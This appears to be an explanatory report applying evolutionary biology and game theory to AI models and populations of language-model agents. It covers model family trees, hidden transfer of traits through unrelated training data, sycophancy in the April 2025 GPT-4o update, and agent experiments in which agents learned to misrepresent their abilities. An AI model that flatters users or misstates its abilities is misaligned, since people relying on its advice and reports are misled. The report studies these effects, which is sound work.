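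Agents that run longer have more time to change. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents in ChatGPT that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. A dot has the same memory whether its user reaches it through the app or by text message. If it records a mistaken rule about its user's wishes on Monday, that rule can affect its work for the rest of the week.

The contents of the fast channel can also outlast the weights. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* that outputs may differ when users continue older chats. The new model starts from text that an earlier model helped to write, which reflects any habits the earlier model picked up from the user. Such text may persist through several releases.

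### Family trees of two million models

Developers on Hugging Face can state which model theirs came from, so there is a partial record of descent for fine-tuned models. Laufer and colleagues used these statements to draw family trees. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and the rest compressed copies, but only two of the 18 have descendants. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

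Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing models' metadata, the labels that describe a model's licence, languages, task and other features. They gave rare terms more weight than common ones when calculating similarity. Models from one family were more alike than models paired at random, as a biologist would expect. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent ("siblings") were more like each other than either was like the parent.

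Random mutation would make sibling models less similar to each other than to their parent, the opposite of the observed pattern. If a parent has 100 features and each child changes ten of them at random, a child shares 90 features with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81 because each has its own changes. If developers instead make the same ten changes to both children, the siblings share all 100 features with each other and 90 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes between parent and child are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

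This tendency is strong in licences, which differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases. Of these changes, 84% fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences towards permissive ones. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages than their parents and to shift towards English. In the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, mutations are equally likely to go either way and selection provides the direction. In AI systems, much of the direction comes from the developers who make the changes, so forecasting would require knowing what they want.

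However, these features are only labels, and a fine-tuned model can keep its parent's licence and language while answering questions very differently. Software tools may also fill in the same labels for many developers, which would make siblings look alike even if the models differed. About 30% of the derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Testing whether related models behave alike would require giving the same prompts to parents, siblings and unrelated models.

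The trees also leave out links that developers did not record. Some developers merge two or more models into one, which then has several parents. Merges were rare enough that Laufer and colleagues excluded them from their analysis of inheritance. If merges become common, methods designed for clones, which have a single parent, will be less useful.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from text that another model wrote, even when the text does not mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, in experiments that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. They worked in three steps:

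1. They instructed a "teacher" model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. They had the teacher produce unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on this material and asked it ordinary questions.

The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal too, and some of its answers contained cat puns, although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights. Another team reported it in a small Gemma model.

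This form of inheritance could be absent from a family tree, because the teacher need not be recorded as the student's parent. It is also harder to block than the route through shared text described in the previous section, because a developer who deleted every sentence about cats would remove nothing from a list of numbers.

It is uncertain how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the effect may matter less when developers retrain all of a model's weights. The paper also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable.

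### An update that users liked

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-documented case in which users' reactions changed a model's weights. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's responses and adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely. For this update, it added ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the updated model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

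OpenAI's tests before the launch did not prevent this. The model did well on most of the company's benchmarks, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and launched it.

OpenAI then made two changes at different speeds. It completed the launch on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had enough evidence to act. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which immediately reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It didn't need to retrain the model because it still had the old weights, much as a biologist can thaw a frozen sample of an earlier strain.

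This case covers only part of a feedback loop. Users' ratings affected the model, and the changed model affected how users reacted in the trial, but OpenAI withdrew the update before those reactions could shape another round of training. The environment was also changing for other reasons. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made excessive agreement more harmful.

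It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have caused the problem. Isolating the effect of the new ratings would require training the same update without them. OpenAI has since continued to use feedback in some form. According to its *Model release notes*, GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

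### Dividing a change between two versions

The Price equation can separate the effect of users moving between versions from the effect of changes in the versions themselves. In this invented example, the trait is the share of replies in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim:

| | Version A | Version B | Average of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies, date 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
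| Share of replies, date 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Rate of agreement, date 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Rate of agreement, date 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Lineage sorting is the change in shares multiplied by the earlier rates of agreement. Change within versions is the change in those rates multiplied by the later shares:

sorting = 0.40 × (0.4 − 0.7) + 0.60 × (0.6 − 0.3) = +0.06

change within versions = 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.40) + 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.60) = −0.07

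The total is −0.01, so the average barely moves. The algal example above used the later trait values for sorting, which here would give +0.075 and −0.085. Either way, two fairly large changes nearly cancel, so someone who watched only the total would see almost nothing, as in a cryptic cycle.

The difference matters for predicting what happens next. Suppose new instructions made both versions less agreeable, and the company then keeps those instructions. If users continue moving to version B until nobody uses A, the average rises from 0.45 to 0.55 even though neither version changes again. An observer could anticipate this rise from the sorting term, but not from the average on date 2.

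The answer also depends on how the researcher defines a lineage. If one company owns both versions and the researcher groups replies by company, the whole −0.01 counts as change within a lineage. Grouping by company is reasonable for comparing rival firms, but it would hide the movement from A to B.

The sorting term also does not explain why users moved. They may have liked being agreed with, in which case selection favoured the trait itself. But version B may have been cheaper, or the company may have transferred them automatically. A researcher could compare people who chose freely between the versions at the same price with people whom the company transferred. To test whether users prefer agreement in particular, the developer would need to offer two versions that differ in little else.

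## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Records of real AI products rarely show what would have happened without selection. Researchers can test the effect of selection in small simulated populations, where copies of a language model play a game and the most successful ones pass on their instructions. Most of these experiments test whether agents will cooperate, but the same standards apply to them as to biologists' experiments with rotifers and algae.

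### Generosity over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair gave away some of its units while the other received twice that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After the last round, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The models' weights never changed, so the new agents inherited only text.

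The experiment was run five times with each of three 2024 models, for ten generations each time. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation failed in two of the five runs, which began with average donations of 44% and 47%. The successful runs began with 50% to 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But even if the starting level made no difference, the two runs that failed would be the two with the lowest initial donations one time in ten.

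It is also unclear how much of the rise came from selection. Suppose the agents give 50% on average, the six survivors give 52%, and the six newcomers give 58%. The average rises five points to 55%. Selection accounts for two of those points, and the other three come from how newcomers rewrite the advice they read. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. They acknowledge that they did not rule out a bias in how newcomers rewrite advice.

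### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player gets none. For each model and style of prompt, the team collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code.

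Populations of 12 players then competed. Each player played every other player for 1,000 rounds. One player then reproduced, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and its copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until all 12 players had the same attitude. A copy inherited only the attitude and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match.

The table shows how often aggressive players took over in 100 runs with GPT-4o's strategies:

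| Prompt | Starting with 4 aggressive players of 12 | Starting with 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description of the game | 14% | 66% |
| The same, then self-criticism and a rewrite | 19% | 49% |
| A story without game-theory terms | 13% | 35% |
| Expected from chance alone | 33% | 67% |

The wording of the prompt changed which strategies were evolutionarily stable. With the plain prompt, aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round against an aggressive opponent, and the other two kinds earned 1.55, so aggression was stable. After self-criticism, aggressive strategies earned 2.20 against an aggressive opponent, but cooperative ones earned 2.53, so aggression was no longer stable.

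In runs that used self-criticism and started with eight aggressive players out of 12, the aggressive players took over about half the time, although they earned about 12% less than the others. This happened because the population was small. With only 12 players, a group that starts with eight members and has a disadvantage of that size would take over by chance in about half of runs. With 120 players in the same proportions, it would take over in less than 1%.

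### Learning without selection

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which agents learned but never died or reproduced. In each population, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each agent picked one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and every population settled on a single name. Populations of all but the oldest model did so within about 15 rounds.

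The populations also had preferences that single agents lacked. When the only names were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without memories chose each about half the time. But after failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases, while after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q in only 45%. Over many meetings, this asymmetry moved populations towards M.

A few agents that always used the other name could sometimes overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name, so these results don't establish a general tipping point.

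Critics objected that the models may just reproduce what their training data contain about this game, and that repeating a successful name is trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the game is a standard test and that the objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The objection is partly persuasive about the convergence on one name, which simple mathematical models also predict, but it does not explain why groups prefer M when individuals do not.

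Learning can also involve explicit agreement. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents learn from observed results and vote on a norm for the next round, while simpler programmed agents copy the settings of higher earners. The two groups are different kinds of agents, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of learning from those of selection.

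### Selection without learning

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, agents had no memory and received no feedback, but went bankrupt if they lost too much money. Each population had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for submitting an answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Each bankrupt agent's replacement received a rewritten version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

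A third condition kept the rewriting but removed selection, by replacing two random agents per round with rewritten copies of other random agents. Each condition had ten runs:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
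| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

Charging for tokens made the agents almost useless at arithmetic, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their working make fewer mistakes but use more tokens, so selection for short answers also removed the working. Nobody had told the agents about the charge, so they could not have planned this change.

The condition without selection provides a control, which Vallinder and Hughes lacked. Accuracy rose by 29 points in this condition, apparently because rewritten instructions tend to call for more careful work, though the rise was not statistically significant with ten runs. Compared with this control, selection raised accuracy by 27 points in the market with fines, rather than 57. The true effect may be larger than 27 points, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so rewriting had less opportunity to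 change the instructions than in the control.

Twenty-five rounds were probably too few for the other market to settle. At the end, the average agent was writing 160 tokens and earning 100 units, so it was losing 60 units per round and heading for bankruptcy.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities. This experiment involved learning but no selection between agents. Because its task differed from the arithmetic market, comparing the two does not show whether learning or selection is faster or stronger.

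### Larger groups and a shared resource

Selection can have very different results in small and large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models wrote their strategies in advance. After each generation, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

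When users played in groups of 64, public-spirited instructions fell to between 9% and 19% of the population in all three games. In groups of four, they kept a share of between 18% and 56%. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and such groups earn enough to attract imitators.

One of the three games includes a resource that changes with how the agents harvest it. If every player harvests with restraint, the stock recovers fully each round. If half harvest intensively, a full stock drops to 62.5% after one round, and if all do, it disappears for the rest of the game. The stock starts full in every new game, so depletion does not carry over from one generation to the next. Intensive harvesting also earns twice as much as restraint at any stock level. Depletion therefore shrinks the advantage of intensive harvesting within a group but never reverses it, whereas a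 shortage of rotifers reverses selection on algal defences.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that current models often fail to adjust to the stakes. Six players contributed to a fund over ten rounds, and if the fund missed its target, a catastrophe could destroy their savings. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions for most of them, but describing the game more neutrally did not.

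The team then used payoffs from its games to calculate which models selection would favour. In a population of six, the model that contributed least did best. In a population of 30, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. No agents reproduced in the experiment, and the calculation assumes the same separation of timescales as invasion analysis.

How agents behave without selection is therefore a poor guide to what selection would favour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) gives another example. As payoffs grew, the language models cooperated more, while a standard model of selection in a finite population moved towards defection.

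### Populations that grow and shrink

All the selection experiments so far held the number of agents constant. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) let agents reproduce, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. But food was abundant and all the agents started with the same prompt, so the population resembled a single algal clone growing in fresh medium.

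Zhou, Tang and colleagues came closer to a full feedback loop in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025). Their agents lived in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they hunted, shared food, fought, had children and gathered plants that ran out and grew back. Each agent had instructions to care about itself, its relatives, those who reciprocated, or everyone, and its children inherited those instructions without mutation. In 20 runs across four settings, selfish agents did badly, while agents that cared about everyone or those who reciprocated survived most consistently.

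In this design, the number of agents changes, and the agents inherit traits, learn from memory and can deplete their food supply. However, children inherited their parents' type in every setting. To find out whether evolution affected the population's size or its food supply, the team would also need runs in which newborns received a type at random.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents also need energy, reproduce and die, and they can leave texts that later agents read and extend. These texts formed branching lineages, and differences between runs could often be traced to particular inventions. Agents change their environment in two ways, by altering their food supply and the information their successors start with.

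### What is missing

The table compares the experiments that had selection between agents with the biological standard:

| Experiment | Comparison without selection | Number of agents | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | No | Fixed at 12 | Resets each generation |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Only a calculation of chance | Fixed at 12 | Fixed rules |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | Fixed at 20 | Fixed rules |
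| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | No | Fixed at 512 | Stock responds, then resets |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Changes | Food runs out and regrows |

None of these experiments demonstrates a complete eco-evolutionary feedback. The experiment with the most ecology lacks the kind of control used in the best-controlled one, which has no ecology. Nobody appears to have varied learning and selection separately in the same population.

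In several of these experiments, all the agents in a population share one base model. They tend to rewrite instructions in the same direction and make similar mistakes, so 20 agents in one run are closer to one independent observation than to 20. Pilgrim and colleagues rightly analyse their results by run. The choice of model can affect the results as much as the rules do. In the 2026 simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini agents reached 80% of the population in one game with groups of 64, while selfish Claude agents reached 5%.

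### A design that would close the loop

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could separate learning, selection and feedback from the environment. Suppose agents harvest a shared stock, and each unit of effort earns 10 units of energy when the stock is full, proportionally less when it is not, and always costs 4. Hard work then pays only while the stock is more than 40% full, so depletion can reverse selection. Agents with enough energy reproduce, and those with none die. Newborns inherit a rewritten copy of their parent's instructions but none of its memories. The experimenters would vary three things:

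- **Learning.** Agents either keep their memories for life or lose them after every round.
- **Selection.** Either the rules decide who dies and who reproduces, or each death and birth falls on a random agent. In the random version, an agent that has run out of energy takes over the energy of the one that dies in its place. Numbers can then still follow the food supply, but no type has an advantage.
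- **Environment.** The stock either responds to the harvest or replays the record of an earlier run. In a replay, agents experience the same booms and shortages but cannot affect them.

This gives eight conditions. Here are made-up results for the average effort per agent after 100 generations:

| Learning | Selection | Replayed stock | Responsive stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 | 10 |
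| On | Off | 12 | 11 |
| Off | On | 16 | 12 |
| On | On | 18 | 9 |

With a replayed stock, selection raises effort by 6, with or without learning. With a responsive stock, it raises effort by 2 without learning and lowers it by 2 with learning. The feedback therefore reduces the effect of selection by 4 without learning and by 8 with learning. An experiment that varied one factor at a time could not detect this difference.

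Final averages could miss a cycle, so the experimenters would also need to record the stock, the number of agents and their effort in every round. They could save each generation's instructions and later test them in agents with empty memories, which would separate inherited changes from learned ones.

Another way to tell learning from selection is to vary the starting mixture of agents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves that the time selection needs grows with the logarithm of how rare the better type is at first, while the time needed when every agent learns has an upper limit that does not depend on that rarity. If the better type has a growth advantage of 0.1 per generation, it needs about 46 generations to multiply a hundredfold and 138 to multiply a millionfold. If all agents instead close a tenth of their gap to the best behaviour in each generation, the gap halves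 in about seven generations, whatever the starting mixture.

To guard against effects of prompt wording, the experimenters could write the instructions in ten different ways and, with ten runs per condition, use each version once in all eight conditions. A result that held for only one or two versions would then be easy to spot. They should also repeat the experiment with at least one other base model. Cost is not a serious obstacle. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 for a ten-generation run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At a similar price per generation, 80 runs of 100 generations would cost about $8,000 per model.

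## Whether equilibrium predictions hold when agents update fast

Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from their games to calculate which language models selection would favour. This calculation is a useful forecast only if an equilibrium exists, the population reaches it, and it lasts long enough to matter. Existence is usually the easiest to establish. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Whether agents reach an equilibrium depends on how they update.

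### The Hawk–Dove game in rounds

When a share x of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 1 − 2x more than a dove, so the ESS is at x = 0.5. Suppose players measure their payoffs once per round and then change the mix:

new share = x + η × x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

Here η is how far the mix shifts before anyone measures payoffs again. It is large if players react strongly or if rounds are long. Starting from 30% hawks, the share changes as follows:

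| Round | η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.552 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.475 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.469 | 0.512 | 0.724 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 0.494 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.503 | 0.724 |

Close to the ESS, each round multiplies the share's distance from it by 1 − η/2. When η is 1, the distance halves each round. When η is 3, the share overshoots the ESS each round, but the distance still halves. When η is above 4, each overshoot is larger than the last. At η = 5, the share ends up alternating between 0.276 and 0.724, so the ESS matches the average share but not the share in any single round.

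At still higher values of η, the equilibrium prediction can be wrong even about the average share. When η is 6.4, the share alternates either between 0.15 and 0.72, averaging 0.44, or between 0.28 and 0.85, averaging 0.56, depending on where it started.

These swings occur because the players act on outdated payoffs. If they adjusted continuously to current payoffs, the share would approach 0.5 smoothly, no matter how strongly they reacted.

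The average is more reliable under another common rule, which multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its payoff. The logarithm of the ratio of hawks to doves then changes by η(1 − 2x) each round. This logarithm stays bounded because the rule pushes extreme mixes back, so its average change per round approaches zero. The average share of hawks therefore approaches 0.5 for any η, even though at η = 5 the share alternates between 0.14 and 0.86.

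### Cycles in zero-sum games

In some games, players don't settle even if they respond continuously to current payoffs. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they don't. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Let x and y be the players' probabilities of showing heads, and suppose each action gains share in proportion to its payoff advantage. The product x(1 − x) × y(1 − y) then never changes. It equals 1/16 only at the equilibrium, so players who start anywhere else never reach it. If one starts at 80% heads and the other at 50%, both probabilities keep swinging between 20% and 80%.

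Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the learning rules they studied, a player favours the actions that would have earned most so far, with a penalty for relying on too few. If some equilibrium uses every action, then from almost every starting point the players' strategies keep returning close to where they began. This holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who compete in pairs.

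If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour still converges to equilibrium, but that is poor evidence that the system has settled. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites results in which averages converge while play itself is periodic, chaotic or diverging.

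### A game that no rule settles

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no deterministic, continuous learning rule can reach equilibrium in every game if it leaves players where they are at every Nash equilibrium. Their counterexample is a game with two players and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategy mixes has no hole, so a set of equilibria that reliably attracted every mix could not have one either. Because the loop has a hole, no such rule can reliably bring every mix to equilibrium in this game.

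The theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence, which requires some quantity to fall along every path outside the equilibria and stay constant along each connected set of equilibria. Under one rule discussed in the paper, every path ends at an equilibrium, but small disturbances could carry the players along the line of equilibria and back to where they began. That rule does not count as convergent, so the theorem is partly about robustness to such disturbances.

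The result also depends on an unusual game, because a small random change in the payoffs would almost always break up the loop of equilibria. For ordinary games with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge. It first computes an equilibrium and then moves directly toward it, but nobody knows a fast general way to compute one. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that a computationally practical rule that converged in every game would imply fast algorithms for a whole class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

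The difficulty remains even if players aim only for an approximate equilibrium. A 2022 preprint by Milionis and colleagues describes a family of games, not just isolated exceptions, in which no deterministic rule converges to the set of approximate equilibria. They count a mix as approximate if each player is within a small margin of the best possible payoff, and their method works for margins up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the result assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium, which is a stronger requirement than stopping at every exact one. The theorem also does not cover random rules. Players who keep jumping to random mixes will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take an extremely long time.

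The cycles in matching pennies are a more serious warning for forecasting than the impossibility theorem, because they occur in a simple game under common learning rules. Numerical studies such as *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* suggest that complicated games often behave worse.

Some researchers have replaced Nash equilibrium with a description of where play goes in the long run. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes predicting the states that play keeps returning to, including cycles. *α-Rank* evaluates AI agents by how much time evolving populations spend using each strategy. But like invasion analysis, it assumes mutations are rare, which is a weakness when agents update fast.

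### Games that change their own environment

Payoffs can also change because of how the players behave. In Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, cooperators restore a shared environment and defectors degrade it. If x is the share of cooperators and n is the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich), then:

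dn/dt = ε × n(1 − n) × [θx − (1 − x)]

Here θ is how fast cooperators restore the environment compared with how fast defectors degrade it, and ε is how fast the environment changes relative to strategies. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) describes the resulting cycle, in which defectors take over in a rich environment and degrade it, cooperators recover and restore it, and defectors invade again.

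Even long-run averages can mislead. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) explains that the path can approach a cycle between the extreme states. Each stay near an extreme then lasts longer than the one before. If every stay were twice as long as the last, the share of time spent so far in a rich environment would keep swinging between one third and two thirds.

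In Weitz's model, whether the cycle persists does not depend on ε. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, reached the opposite conclusion for environments that renew themselves or decay. In a simple version with a pollutant, x is the share of players with low emissions and n is the quality of the environment:

dn/dt = ε × (x − n)

With one set of payoffs from their paper, low emitters earn 1 + 2x − 2n − 3xn more than high emitters. The equilibrium is at x = n = 0.58 however fast the environment changes, but it is stable only if the environment's speed, ε, is above about 0.065. Below that, the population cycles.

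This happens because, near the equilibrium, each strategy earns a slightly higher payoff as it becomes more common. A small shift in strategies therefore grows until changes in the environment reverse it, and a slow environment responds too late. As in the earlier models where stability depended on V, knowing the equilibrium isn't enough to predict this.

The two papers reach different results because Weitz's environment moves all the way to one extreme for almost any fixed share of cooperators, instead of settling in between. Tilman and colleagues show that this is a limiting case in which every part of the environment tips at exactly the same share of cooperators. If the tipping points vary at all, relative speed matters. Some variation is likely in any real environment, so it is safer to assume that speed matters. This is consistent with simulations in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with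 localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where resources differ from place to place and oscillations gave way to an equilibrium once the resources updated fast enough.

A slowly changing environment is not enough to cause cycles, however. In a simple fishery, Tilman and colleagues found no cycles at any speed, because the gain from fishing harder does not depend on how many others do so. Letting fish prices fall as catches rose did not produce cycles either. But cycles could occur if fishers became more efficient as their method became more common, for instance by learning from each other.

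The harvesting experiment proposed in the previous section has the same kind of payoffs as the fishery. With two levels of effort and a fixed number of agents, this theory predicts a steady mixture. A cycle would suggest another cause, such as agents copying each other's techniques. Random events could also matter, and *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (2025) studies their effect when payoffs depend on population density.

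### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges more interest, default becomes more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and ask whether a model settles if its developer repeatedly retrains it on the data that the last version produced.

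Their answer depends on three numbers, and ε has a new meaning here:

- ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β is the most the slope of the training loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how strongly it penalises moving away from the best parameters.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For a model that predicts one average and is trained on squared errors, β and γ are equal, so this condition requires the outcome to move less than the prediction does.

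For example, suppose a company repeatedly sets the average length of a model's answers to whatever length users preferred last time, and users tire of long answers. If users prefer 480 words minus 0.6 times the current length, a starting length of 400 words is followed by 240, 336 and 278, which approach the equilibrium of 300. If they prefer 660 words minus 1.2 times the current length, the equilibrium is still 300, but a starting length of 310 words is followed by 288, 314 and 283, and the swings keep growing.

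Smaller updates can prevent this kind of overshooting. If the company moves only halfway to the preferred length each time, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size in one round. But if longer answers make users want still longer ones, by 1.2 words for each extra word, the length moves further from equilibrium each round, and smaller updates only slow this down. A general guarantee has to cover both cases. This fits the finding in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that γ/β is also a sharp limit for gradient descent, which changes a model in small steps.

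Convergence is also easier when some of the data do not respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if at least a fraction α of the data is unaffected, the multiplier falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the example with growing swings, if a quarter of the data were unaffected, the multiplier would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the length would settle. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves convergence for a more cautious form of retraining, which fits the model to the worst-case data close to those observed.

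Sometimes no equilibrium exists. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could have this problem if every driver avoided whichever road it predicted would be busy.

A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. In another example, a coin's bias increases with the bias that the model predicts. If the coin's own bias is 0.2 and a quarter of the predicted bias is added to it, retraining settles on a prediction of 0.27. The model's errors would be smallest at 0.40, because predicting a larger bias makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

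These guarantees do not carry over directly to large language models, whose training loss lacks the required curvature. Perdomo and colleagues show that without that curvature, retraining can alternate forever even if the data barely respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that there is no guarantee if any of the three assumptions fails.

The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. In effect, it assumes that users finish adjusting to each version before the next round of training, which is a separation of timescales. If a company releases a new version every few weeks, some of its data will reflect habits that users formed with earlier versions.

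### The case for equilibrium analysis

An equilibrium can limit what is possible even when a population never reaches it. In the zero-sum games that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, the actions that survive are the ones used in equilibrium, although their shares keep changing. An analyst who only wants to know whether a strategy will disappear may not need to model those changes.

Damping, which makes swings shrink, is also common. If each player in matching pennies also drifts back towards an even mix at a rate of 10% per unit of time, perhaps through mistakes or experimentation, small swings halve about once per cycle. Varied tipping points have a similar effect in the environmental games. Designers can also add damping deliberately. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) turns cycling into convergence through regularization, a change to the players'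 rewards that depends on their own strategies.

Designers can also slow updates. In the Hawk–Dove game with η = 5, letting only half the players revise their strategy in each round reduces the effective η to 2.5, and the share settles at 0.5. A company could move users to a new model in stages. Slowing updates does not always help, because in one of the earlier two-variable models the population settled only if evolution was fast enough.

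These are good reasons to start with an equilibrium, but it is a weak basis for predicting a population's state on a particular date, especially if agents act on old information or change faster than their environment.

### Checks before relying on an equilibrium

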